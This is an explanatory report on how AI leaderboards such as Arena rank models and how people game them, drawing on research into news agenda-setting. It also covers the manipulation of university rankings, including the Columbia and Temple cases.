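# Public AI rankings and leaderboards as instruments of influence

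## What public AI rankings are and why anyone would want to move them

A public AI ranking is a published list that orders AI models, or the companies that build them, by how good they are. Some rankings are based on users' votes, others on test scores, experts' grades or market prices. Most rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In this report, the ranker is the organisation that publishes a ranking, and a developer is a company or laboratory whose models appear in it.

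New models arrive faster than most people can try them. Arena, a website that ranks models by its visitors' votes, added models to at least one of its boards on 17 of the first 24 days of October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A journalist covering a launch or a firm about to sign a contract rarely has time to test the candidates, and a ranking offers a quick answer. Because people rely on rankings this way, they have reason to care where a model stands, and some have reason to try to change its position.

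### Votes, tests and bets

Arena is the best-known ranking built on votes. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or presses a button for "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. If a visitor votes already knowing the names, the vote does not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Two Google models led it, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520.

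The older method is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which every model receives a score. A composite index averages several benchmarks into one number. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 4.0, since replaced, averaged ten benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led it with a score of 51, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. For that version, the firm replaced three widely used tests that the top models had largely mastered with less familiar ones covering economically useful work and the recall of facts without guessing. Fixed tests become less useful as models master them, and their questions can also leak into the text on which developers train their models. Chiang and colleagues offered live voting partly to address this leakage.

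A prediction market ranks companies without testing their models. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Polymarket, an online exchange, has offered contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month, and has settled them by the order of models on Arena. The prices of these contracts are therefore forecasts of Arena's ranking, and traders have money at stake in the result.

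### How votes become a score

The obvious way to turn votes into an order would be to compare each model's share of wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain why that would mislead: a win over a weak opponent would count as much as a win over a strong one. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength and supposes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

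P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Because each model gets a single number, the method can use shared opponents to compare two models that never faced each other. But it assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C, regardless of how voters judge that pair.

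At first the site used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight than old ones. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December announcement by the group that then ran the site, explained that it moved away from Elo because most models stay the same after release and the organisers held the complete record of votes, so the order in which votes arrived should not matter. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) adds that an Elo ranking depends partly on whoever chooses how drastically one result moves the ratings.

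Arena kept the chess scale, however. The strengths come out as small decimals, and the code that Zhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, took from the site's own notebook stretches them with a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. A model's score is therefore 1,000 plus its strength times 400/ln 10, or about 174. In terms of scores the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

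The 1,000 has no effect because only the differences between ratings count. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time, according to a worked chess example from the University at Buffalo.

Leads at the top of AI rankings are far smaller. A model with a 17-point lead should win about 52.4% of comparisons (1/(1 + 10^(−17/400)) ≈ 0.524). Singh and colleagues found this gap between two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, which they entered in March 2025. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other developers' models landed between them. When Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at Arena in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, first and twentieth place were about 56 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of 58% (400 × log₁₀(0.58/0.42) ≈ 56). On the November 2026 board, the top fifteen models were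 within 34 points of each other.

A rough calculation shows how many votes it takes to tell such gaps from chance. If n people compare two equally good models directly, each model's share of the vote will fall within about 0.98/√n of one half in 19 cases out of 20. The table gives the number of direct votes at which a model's expected share exceeds one half by that margin.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins | Direct votes needed |
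|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 460,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 17 | 52.4% | about 1,600 |
| 34 | 54.9% | about 400 |
| 56 | 58.0% | about 150 |

Hays and colleagues say that a pair of models on Arena usually gets tens to hundreds of votes. The table somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the Bradley–Terry fit also uses indirect comparisons, but such small samples still explain why neighbours near the top can swap places when neither model has changed. On the same day in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's software and IT services category by a single point.

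Rankers can publish this uncertainty, and Arena does. Beside each model's raw rank, which allows no ties, Arena now shows a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals permit. On a board of 21 December 2025 with only 52,096 votes in all, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had a Baidu model in first place based on 179 votes. Its score had a margin of 47 points either way, and its rank spread ran from 1 to 38. Anyone who read only the top line would have thought that Baidu led. Arena's current policy is to list a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, which narrows the margin but doesn't remove it.

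### Measurement and instrument

People use rankings both as measurements and as instruments of influence. A buyer who consults one to choose a model treats the model's position as evidence of quality. A developer who wants first place in time for a product launch is interested in how that position will affect an audience.

The same ranking can both measure models and change what developers build. Chiang and colleagues compared visitors' votes with the judgements of expert raters and found good agreement, as one would want from a measurement. In the same paper, they described their leaderboard as one of the most referenced in the field and reported that leading developers widely cited it. LMArena later told visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released", and Arena's home page is now titled "The Official AI Ranking & LLM Leaderboard".

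First place on a leaderboard is worth having only while the audience believes it reflects quality. Anyone who gains a position by other means relies on credibility that honest results built.

A model that reaches the top of a ranking is supposed to attract notice from journalists and customers, which then brings sales, investment or a better reputation. Singh and colleagues wrote that Chatbot Arena held "enormous sway" over the media, the AI industry and academia. Hays and colleagues likewise cite consumers, investors and technology companies that treat such rankings as economically relevant. Neither paper measures how much attention or money a given rise brings, so this remains only a plausible account of motives.

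In their mathematical analysis, Hays and colleagues assume that each developer attaches a value to winning each of several leaderboards, such as the one for all models or the one for models below a certain price, and receives that value only if one of its own models comes first. The assumption is stark, but it captures something the score scale hides. A seven-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answers only slightly more often, yet it can decide which developer receives the full value.

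### Who can move a ranking

Developers have the most direct means of moving a ranking, because they decide what to enter. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer choose the standing instructions its model receives and privately test several unreleased variants under hidden names before a launch.

The people who run a ranking decide which data to count and how to adjust them. In May 2026 Arena began to include votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into anonymous contests, and warned that scores might shift slightly. Its staff had found that the new votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation, and they adjusted the statistical fit for both. There is no reason to see bad faith in this, but different choices about which votes to admit and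 which biases to correct would have produced somewhat different scores. Rankers also have interests of their own. Arena, for example, sells evaluations to developers and other customers.

Outsiders can also influence the rankings. Arena invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like, and those visitors may include fans, competitors' employees or traders holding contracts whose payout depends on the leaderboard. A trader might profit as easily from pushing a model down as from pushing one up. The founders foresaw some of this, and Chiang and colleagues included a statistical test for spotting internet addresses whose votes depart from the usual pattern.

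### Improvement, gaming and falsification

Wanting a higher rank is not in itself a problem, and developers ordinarily get one by building a better model. GPT-4 Turbo topped the scores LMSYS published in December 2023, and the same version ranked 284th on the November 2026 leaderboard. Chance and clever tactics might explain a few of those places, but it is very hard to see how they could explain most of them. The competition that the ranking encouraged coincided with newer models that people preferred by a wide margin.

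Gaming means raising a position by means that do not raise the quality the ranking is supposed to measure. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's later statement that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that the public could download. There is some case that tuning a model to please voters is not gaming if the ranking measures only how much voters like an answer. That case is much weaker if readers take the score to describe the model they can obtain, because the work on the special entry did not improve that model. Whether a tactic counts as gaming therefore depends on what the ranking is for, which rankers do not always state.

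Falsification is simpler than gaming because the record itself is untrue. If a developer's own test run gives 72% on a benchmark and the company announces 80%, the announced figure is false regardless of the benchmark's purpose. Gaming can leave every published number accurate, so checking the arithmetic will not expose it.

Gaming is possible because a score can differ from the quality it is meant to measure. Until 30 September 2026, one of Arena's scores for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, credited a model only for fixing a mistake right after a user's correction. A model that often made mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit than one that got things right the first time, which earned none. Developers may not have exploited this flaw, but one who trained a model to maximise the score would have had no reason to prevent its mistakes. Arena noticed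 the flaw and changed the score.

The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Singh and colleagues quote it in two versions. In Goodhart's own version, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The original is the safer guide because it describes a tendency, while the popular version implies that every ranking anyone cares about is a bad measure. Applied to Arena, the regularity is that models with higher scores are generally more useful, and the pressure comes from developers who want the score. Neither version gives the size of the effect, so only observation can show whether a ranking under pressure loses a little of its value as evidence or nearly all of it.

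## How rankings and news coverage direct public attention

There is little direct evidence that a high place in an AI ranking brings attention, or that the attention brings users or money. Far more evidence comes from politics and higher education. Communication researchers have studied for half a century how political news coverage affects what people think about, and economists have measured how published college rankings affect applications.

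The political research centres on agenda-setting, the theory that news coverage influences which subjects the public considers important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". On this account, coverage changes a subject's salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind, but may not change people's opinion of it.

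### Voters and the news in Chapel Hill

The first empirical test took place during the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), compared the priorities of 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with the news they could see. They drew names at random from the voter lists of five precincts and kept only people who had not definitely decided how to vote, because these people seemed most open to campaign information. Interviewers asked each person which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

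Over the same weeks, the researchers collected political coverage from the nine outlets that supplied nearly all of the town's campaign news: four North Carolina newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. Coders sorted the coverage and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories and marked each news item as major or minor by its length and position. A television story counted as major if it ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories.

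In McCombs and Shaw's study, the correlation between the media's emphasis on the main issues and voters' priorities was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they compare voters as a group with the media as a group, not each voter with what that voter read. The breakdown of coverage by party has only five issues, so one or two dominant subjects, such as foreign policy, could produce most of the match. The correlation also varied widely between outlets. For major items, it was 0.96 for the *New York Times* but 0.30 for both news magazines.

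McCombs and Shaw ruled out one competing explanation, that voters notice only the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole better than the news about their favoured party.

The direction of cause was harder to establish. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been printing what readers already cared about. McCombs and Shaw answered that few voters ever see a presidential candidate in person, so most of what they know about events comes through the media. Other studies had also found that editors and readers value quite different news, which made it less likely that editors were following readers. Five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four was based in Chapel Hill, so they could hardly have fitted their coverage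 to that town. But the national outlets could have followed national concerns that Chapel Hill shared. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting.

A later case from Texas makes it less plausible that public concern simply follows events. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004), a review of three decades of work, reports that the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Public concern tracked newspaper coverage, with a correlation of 0.70. Something other than crime itself must have driven the worry, and coverage is the obvious candidate, although editors may also have run more crime stories because frightened readers wanted them.

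### What altered newscasts settled

Separating the two directions required someone other than an editor to choose the news. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) did this by inserting old stories about one national problem into real broadcasts and removing other items to make room. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to take part in a six-day study, which they described as research on how the public evaluates news programmes. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day, watched what they believed was the previous evening's news on each of the next four days, and filled in a second questionnaire 24 hours after the last broadcast.

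In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, totalling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw no defence stories. The group that saw the stories moved defence from sixth to second in its ranking of eight national problems, while the control group's ranking of defence barely changed. A second experiment divided 44 people into three groups, which saw news emphasising defence, pollution or inflation. Defence rose from sixth to fourth in the defence group, and pollution rose from fifth to second in the pollution group. Inflation did not rise, which Iyengar and colleagues attributed to participants having already rated its importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20, leaving little room for an increase.

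These experiments showed that coverage can change viewers' priorities. The researchers chose the stories each group saw, so neither new events nor the viewers' own interests could explain why one group came to worry about defence and another about pollution.

The experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect outside the laboratory. The groups were small, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people instead of individuals, which left fewer independent units than participants. In the first experiment, the researchers also had to merge the defence sessions because people dropped out, so the effect of what people watched could not be separated from the effect of the time of day they watched it. The effects lasted at least a day, which matters for a daily broadcast, but the design could not show whether they lasted a month.

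Viewers who wrote down more objections to the stories increased their ratings of the problem's importance less (a correlation of −0.40 across the second experiment), and people who knew more about politics objected more. Weaver and colleagues report that agenda-setting is strongest for issues outside most people's direct experience, such as foreign policy. If the same holds for AI, headlines about a ranking should influence people who have never compared two models more than they influence programmers who use several every day.

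### Attention without approval

However, drawing attention to a company can change people's behaviour without persuading them to favour it. A scandal, for example, can make a company more prominent and drive customers away. Weaver and colleagues cite a five-year comparison of weeks with and without fatal air crashes or hijackings. In the weeks with them, airlines sold fewer tickets and insurers sold more flight insurance.

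News coverage directs attention partly through priming, people's tendency to judge something by whatever criteria recent coverage has brought to mind. Iyengar and colleagues asked participants to rate President Carter's handling of particular problems and his performance overall. In the second experiment, the correlation between his rating on defence and his overall rating was 0.88 among people who had watched defence stories and 0.53 among the others. The stories appear to have made defence count for more in the overall judgement. In the first experiment, however, the pattern reversed for ratings of Carter's competence.

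Priming can change how people judge a developer without changing their view of the facts, but it helps only developers who do well on the criterion in the news. A month of stories about coding scores would favour the developer whose models people already thought were good at coding, and could hurt a rival known for something else. First place differs from most publicity because it includes a favourable judgement, so it is more likely to help a developer, provided the audience accepts that judgement.

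### How a ranking could enter the news

Later researchers divided agenda-setting into several processes, and a ranking could contribute to each. In the original version, the news affects which objects people think about. A little-known developer whose model appears near the top of a leaderboard may gain simply because people now know it exists.

Second-level agenda-setting concerns which attributes of an object people have in mind when they think about it. In Spain's 1996 election, researchers compared how newspapers described three candidates for prime minister with how voters described them, combining the topic of each remark with its tone. For *El País*, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.86. A study of the 1994 mayoral race in Taipei, which Weaver and colleagues also review, found that the press influenced which traits voters associated with each candidate, but that party, age,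 education and ethnicity better predicted whether voters judged those traits favourably.

A ranking can lead people to judge a model as a whole by one attribute, its position relative to other models. Price, speed, privacy terms and reliability on a particular task then get less attention, unless the ranker publishes separate leaderboards for them. Separate leaderboards for coding or writing also influence which strengths people associate with each developer.

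Agenda-building is the influence of sources on what the news covers. Much of it works through information subsidies, which are materials, such as press releases, that make a story cheap to produce. Weaver and colleagues report that a study of the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* between 1949 and 1969 traced nearly half of their front-page stories to press releases, press conferences and similar material. Judy Turk followed six Louisiana state agencies for eight weeks and found that slightly more than half of what their information officers supplied, most of it in written releases, appeared in the state's main daily newspapers.

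Leaderboards suit news coverage because they are free and frequently updated, reduce a technical comparison to one line, and come from someone other than the company that benefits. Journalists have also long favored stories about who is ahead. In the Chapel Hill data on the 1968 election, analysis of the campaign itself, including whether a candidate had a chance of winning, made up 25% of the major coverage of Nixon, 30% for Humphrey and 35% for Wallace. A change at the top of an AI ranking offers the same kind of story, though the 1968 figures are not evidence of how often editors run it.

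Once one outlet runs the story, others may follow, a process called intermedia agenda-setting. Timothy Crouse's account of the 1972 presidential campaign describes reporters at the Iowa caucuses rewriting their opening lines each time Johnny Apple of the *New York Times* changed his. In an experiment, Charles Whitney and Lee Becker gave experienced news editors a large file of wire-service stories and asked them to choose a smaller set. The editors' choices roughly reproduced the file's mix of subjects, with a correlation of 0.62. When the file held equal numbers of stories on every subject, the editors showed no common pattern, so their apparent agreement about what was newsworthy had come largely from the mix they were given. A ranking could likewise reach people who never visit the ranker's website, after a few widely read outlets have covered it.

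Agenda-building also raises a difficulty for the theory, because if journalists only pass on what their sources supply, the sources set the agenda. The evidence suggests that journalists select from what they are given. Five newspapers' coverage of the candidates' convention speeches in 2000 correlated with the speeches' priorities at an average of 0.48 for George W. Bush and 0.31 for Al Gore. A developer can improve the odds of coverage by topping a ranking, but an editor may still decide that a three-point lead isn't worth reporting.

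### When a published rank changes choices

News research does not cover how people choose between competing products. The best evidence on that comes from the annual ranking of American universities and colleges by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*.

*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) uses U.S. News's revisions of its ranking formula to separate the effect of a college's rank on applications from the effect of its quality. A revision can move a college several places although nothing on campus has changed, so any response from applicants is a response to the rank. Checking whether higher-ranked colleges get more applications would prove little, because good colleges attract students with or without a ranking.

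They found that moving up one place raised the number of applications by about 1%. National universities in the top 50 received an average of about 23,500 applications a year between 2004 and 2013, so moving up one place would bring roughly 235 more. That gives a college a reason to work on its rank as well as its teaching.

Luca and Smith also compared colleges that U.S. News listed by rank with colleges it listed alphabetically. Rank had no effect on applications to the colleges listed alphabetically, even though readers had the quality data and an explanation of the method, and with some effort could have worked out much the same order themselves. Applicants apparently responded to rank only when the magazine sorted the colleges for them.

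A table of AI test scores and a leaderboard sorted by those scores contain the same information, but the college evidence suggests that the sorted list has far more influence. That influence explains why people would compete for a higher position even when the underlying scores are nearly equal. One reason for caution is that U.S. News has generally ranked its stronger colleges and listed the rest alphabetically, so applicants to the two groups may have differed in other ways, including how closely they read the guide.

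*Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) avoids much of that problem by studying page layout. The printed guide always started a new page after the colleges ranked 50th or better. The study compared colleges just above and just below this break, using 2,613 yearly observations from 2004 to 2013. Applications fell by 2% to 6% when a college moved from the top 50 to the next page. The magazine's overall quality score, printed beside the rank, showed no matching drop. The effect was also stronger in the earlier years, when the printed guide mattered more, as one would expect if the page break was responsible.

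Studies disagree about whether each place in a ranking matters. *Study*, a notice from the American Educational Research Association, reports that Reback and Alter linked a place in the U.S. News top 25 to 6% to 10% more applications but found that a college's exact rank did not predict the volume. That conflicts with Luca and Smith's estimate of one point per place. Luca and Smith provide stronger evidence about cause because they used changes in the ranking formula, but the results of Reback and Alter and of Meyer and colleagues indicate that thresholds also matter. None of the three studies supports Hays and colleagues' assumption that only first place has any value.

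It is uncertain whether rankings influence the choice of an AI model as much as the choice of a college. A student chooses a college once, usually without having studied there, and has to rely on reputation. A company can test two AI models on its own documents in an afternoon and switch later if it chose badly. Such testing should make careful buyers rely less on rank. But most people do not test carefully, and even a diligent firm cannot try every model, so buyers may still use rank to choose which two or three to try.

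### What is known about AI rankings

For AI, the closest evidence on how rankings direct attention is usage data. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched Arena scores with usage from January 2025 to September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. They measured usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the tokens matched to Arena scores.

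So people mostly used models that scored well, but this is weak evidence that a high rank attracts users. A 150-point band is so wide that a model at the bottom would lose to the leader about 70% of the time, and the top fifteen models on the November 2026 board fit easily inside it. The figure therefore cannot show whether first place attracts more users than tenth. It also cannot separate the effect of rank from that of quality, since customers probably like the same models that voters do and might have chosen them even if Arena had never existed. Raman and colleagues caution that OpenRouter carries only part of the world's usage and that software picks the model for some of its traffic.

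They also found that usage spread across more models as the top models drew closer together, which fits poorly with the idea that users flock to the leader. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%. By August 2026, the effective number of models in use, a measure that gives heavily used models more weight, was 2.4 times its January 2025 level, and the effective number of developers was 2.7 times as high. People seem to have treated nearly equal models as nearly equal, at least on a service whose customers can easily switch. Prices and differences between tasks may also explain some of the spread.

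For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Seven said they chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues and other people they trusted, and one put the share at 90%. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Participants generally distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide. Those who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models, while researchers in other fields did not.

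Eight people are too few to show how common any of this is. Still, computer scientists ought to be more familiar with leaderboards than most buyers are, yet over half of this group was unfamiliar with them. Rankings may also have influenced participants indirectly. If a colleague who follows the rankings recommends a model and five others adopt it, all five will truthfully say that they relied on a colleague. Sadeghi and colleagues did not trace recommendations to their source, so rankings could have had more influence than the participants realised.

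The evidence on investment is anecdotal. Hays and colleagues cite a single source for their remark about investors and do not test whether those investors would have backed the same company anyway.

Evidence on launch announcements is also anecdotal. Chiang and colleagues mention that developers cite their leaderboard, but not how often they do so at launches or what they gain from it. A study of business schools could be repeated with AI companies. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) examined the websites of 240 American business schools, which could choose among 38 different rankings. They found that 65% of the schools mentioned at least one ranking, and that 72% of those left out or blurred relevant details. A school in 20th place might write "top 20", or one that led only its region might call itself "top-ranked". The top ten schools mentioned rankings least. Schools ranked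 26th to 50th were about 66 percentage points more likely to mention them, perhaps because a famous school has little to gain from advertising its quality.

AI developers can likewise choose which overall leaderboards, categories and benchmarks to publicize. If they behave as the schools did, challengers will promote their ranks more prominently than established leaders will, and will feature the categories in which their models did best. Readers of an announcement would then have to look elsewhere for the model's weaker results.

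The evidence that leaderboard changes affect press coverage also consists mostly of general statements, such as Singh and colleagues' remark about Arena's sway over the media. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured a parallel in prediction markets, where news outlets cited a market's odds about a third more often after sharp price moves. The objection from Chapel Hill applies more strongly to leaderboards, because a model usually reaches first place soon after its launch, when the developer is advertising it and journalists would be writing about it anyway. A burst of stories that week may therefore have nothing to do with the ranking.

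Researchers could use Arena's imprecision to address this problem. When two models are nearly equal, chance partly decides which ranks first, much as a change of formula changed the ranks of colleges that had stayed the same. Researchers could compare news stories, web searches and usage for models that narrowly took the top position with those for models that narrowly missed it, to isolate the effect of the position itself. They could make the same comparison when Arena revises its statistical method and models change places overnight. They would need many cases, because differences in attention after a single close race between two famous developers would mostly reflect the developers' fame.

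## What university rankings show about gaming

Colleges that rise in the U.S. News ranking attract more applicants, so for about forty years their administrators have had a reason to learn how the ranking works. Researchers have interviewed some of those administrators, and court records show in detail how one dean cheated. No AI ranking has such a long history. U.S. News still publishes the ranking, and the 2027 edition, released in September 2026, evaluated nearly 1,700 institutions (Williams, 2026, *These are the top colleges, universities in the 2027 U.S. News rankings*).

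### How U.S. News builds a rank

A graduation rate and a sum of money cannot simply be added together. U.S. News therefore converts each figure to a standardised scale, as UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's no. 2 public school ranking* explains, and then gives each one a weight. In the usual version of this method, a school's standardised score on a measure is its distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread between schools:

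z = (school's figure − average) / standard deviation

overall score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

The weights add up to 1. If spending per student has a weight of 0.10, a school that raises it by one standard deviation gains 0.10 on the overall score. An administrator who knows the weights can work out the cheapest way to raise the school's score.

*An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) gives most of the weights in the formula for the 2022 edition. A survey in which college leaders rated other institutions counted for 20%. The other 80% came from numbers the schools compiled themselves. Graduation and retention rates made up 35% of the total, spending per student 10%, class size 8% and faculty pay 7%. Schools also had to report some of these numbers, including graduation rates but not class sizes, to the federal government, so an outsider could look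 those up.

### How law schools responded

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined how the U.S. News ranking had affected law schools. They visited schools and conducted more than a hundred interviews with deans, professors, admissions officers and other staff. Law schools made a good subject because one ranking dominated the field, whereas business schools had several competing rankings.

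Espeland and Sauder named two mechanisms through which the ranking changed the schools. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Suppose two law schools are equally good and chance places one ten positions higher. Stronger applicants then choose that school and donors give it more money, and after a few years it is better. Reputation surveys, which made up 40% of the law-school score at the time, added to the effect. Few respondents knew much about most of the schools on the form, so last year's ranking was a convenient guide to this year's answers. The undergraduate survey has the same weakness, and its response rate has fallen from 68% in 1989 to 30.8%, according to Kelchen (2023), *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*.

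The other mechanism is commensuration, which means expressing different qualities as amounts of one thing. A school that trains working adults to practise law in their own state has a different purpose from a school that produces professors and federal judges. Once each has a number, the difference in purpose looks like a difference in quality. Anything without a number, such as how well a school serves its region, is left out of the comparison. Commensuration also makes tiny differences visible, and deans had to explain to alumni why their school had fallen several places when almost nothing about it had changed.

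Much of law schools' response to the rankings was to change how they spent money. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores on the law-school admission test, because the ranking formula included entering students' scores. They also sent glossy brochures to the people who filled in the reputation surveys. Admissions officers became more reluctant to take promising applicants whose test scores would lower the median. Career offices grew because the formula also included graduates' employment rates, but their staff spent some of the extra time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs.

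Some of this is arguably not gaming. A bigger career office probably helps some students find work, which is roughly what a ranking should encourage. But the brochures could raise a school's reputation score without changing anything its students would notice.

Other schools could report accurately and still raise their figures by changing who counted. Some steered applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes, which the formula left out at the time, so the median test score rose although the school taught the same people. Some gave their own unemployed graduates short-term jobs around the employment reporting date, which raised the employment rate without any more hiring by outside employers.

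### Columbia's figures

Columbia University entered the ranking of national universities at 18th in 1988 and reached 2nd in the 2022 edition. To find out how it had risen, Michael Thaddeus, who teaches mathematics there, compared the figures behind the rank with other information Columbia had made public.

Class size took the most work to check. Most leading universities publish their class sizes on a standard form called the Common Data Set, but Columbia was one of eight in the top 100 that did not. Thaddeus instead used the university's online course directory to build a spreadsheet of enrolments in arts, sciences and engineering for the two autumn terms that the ranking used. Only classes with at least one undergraduate were supposed to count, but the directory did not show which graduate-level classes had any. He therefore calculated the figures twice, first assuming that undergraduates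 took none of the 939 graduate-level classes in question and then that they took all of them. The two results were close because there were far more lower-level classes (3,798), and both were far from what Columbia had reported.

| Measure | Weight | Reported to U.S. News | Thaddeus's figure | Columbia's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8% for all class sizes | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 57% |
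| Classes with 50 or more students | included above | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% | – |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | at most about 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% | – |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | about 8 to 11 | – |

The last column comes from Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022), published that September. In it, Columbia admitted relying on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees. Its 57% is for a later term than those Thaddeus used, and he had found that classes were growing, so the two figures may be compatible. The admission did not settle whether anyone had meant to mislead. All the errors Thaddeus found favoured Columbia, which is suspicious, but a university that checks only its disappointing numbers could produce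 the same pattern without meaning to mislead.

The dispute over spending was about classification. Columbia told the government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in one year, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its own financial statements put instruction and educational administration at about $2.1 billion and listed $1.2 billion for patient care, which the government report did not list. The two accounts had exactly the same total. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had counted much of the cost of treating patients as teaching. This helped its rank because U.S. News gave full credit for instruction but counted research spending only in proportion to the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia.

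Thaddeus considers a defence of this. Medical students learn by watching doctors treat patients, and none of the government's categories fits a large medical centre well. But Columbia's clinical staff handled about 2.3 million visits in a year when they helped teach 647 medical students. That is more than 3,500 visits per student, so students cannot have been present at most of them. New York University also has a large medical centre, but it kept patient care out of its figure for instruction.

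Columbia followed the rules in reporting its graduation rate. U.S. News counted only students who had started at the university, and more than 30% of Columbia's incoming undergraduates were transfers. In the group that entered in 2012–13, 96% of students who started at Columbia graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfers. Including the transfers would have lowered Columbia's rate to 92% and its rank on that measure from 6th to 26th. Transfer students also tended to receive less generous financial aid. Thaddeus suspected that their exclusion from the ranking had made it easier for Columbia to admit many of them and support them less, though he acknowledged that cause and effect were hard to prove.

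### Temple's false data

Temple University's Fox School of Business in Philadelphia went further and falsified its data. *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (Judge Chung, 2023), the appeals court opinion upholding the former dean's conviction, describes the trial evidence. Porat eventually abolished the committee that studied the rankings and decided what data to submit, and gave its job to one employee, Marjorie O'Neill, who reported directly to him. Porat, O'Neill and a statistics professor, Isaac Gottlieb, worked out how the U.S. News formula operated and falsified the inputs that affected the school's rank.

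For the online MBA, they claimed that every student had taken the GMAT, the standard business-school admission test, when far fewer had. They also misreported students' debts, their undergraduate grades and the number of applicants the school had admitted. For the part-time MBA, they mixed in data from other programmes so that the students appeared to have more work experience.

The online programme rose from 9th place in 2014 to 1st in 2015 and stayed there for four years. The part-time programme went from 53rd to 7th in three years. Between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 academic years, enrolment grew from 133 to 336 in the online programme and from 88 to 194 in the part-time one. Prosecutors estimated that the additional students had paid nearly $40 million in tuition. Gottlieb had told Porat in an email that being first could bring in 100 to 200 more students a year.

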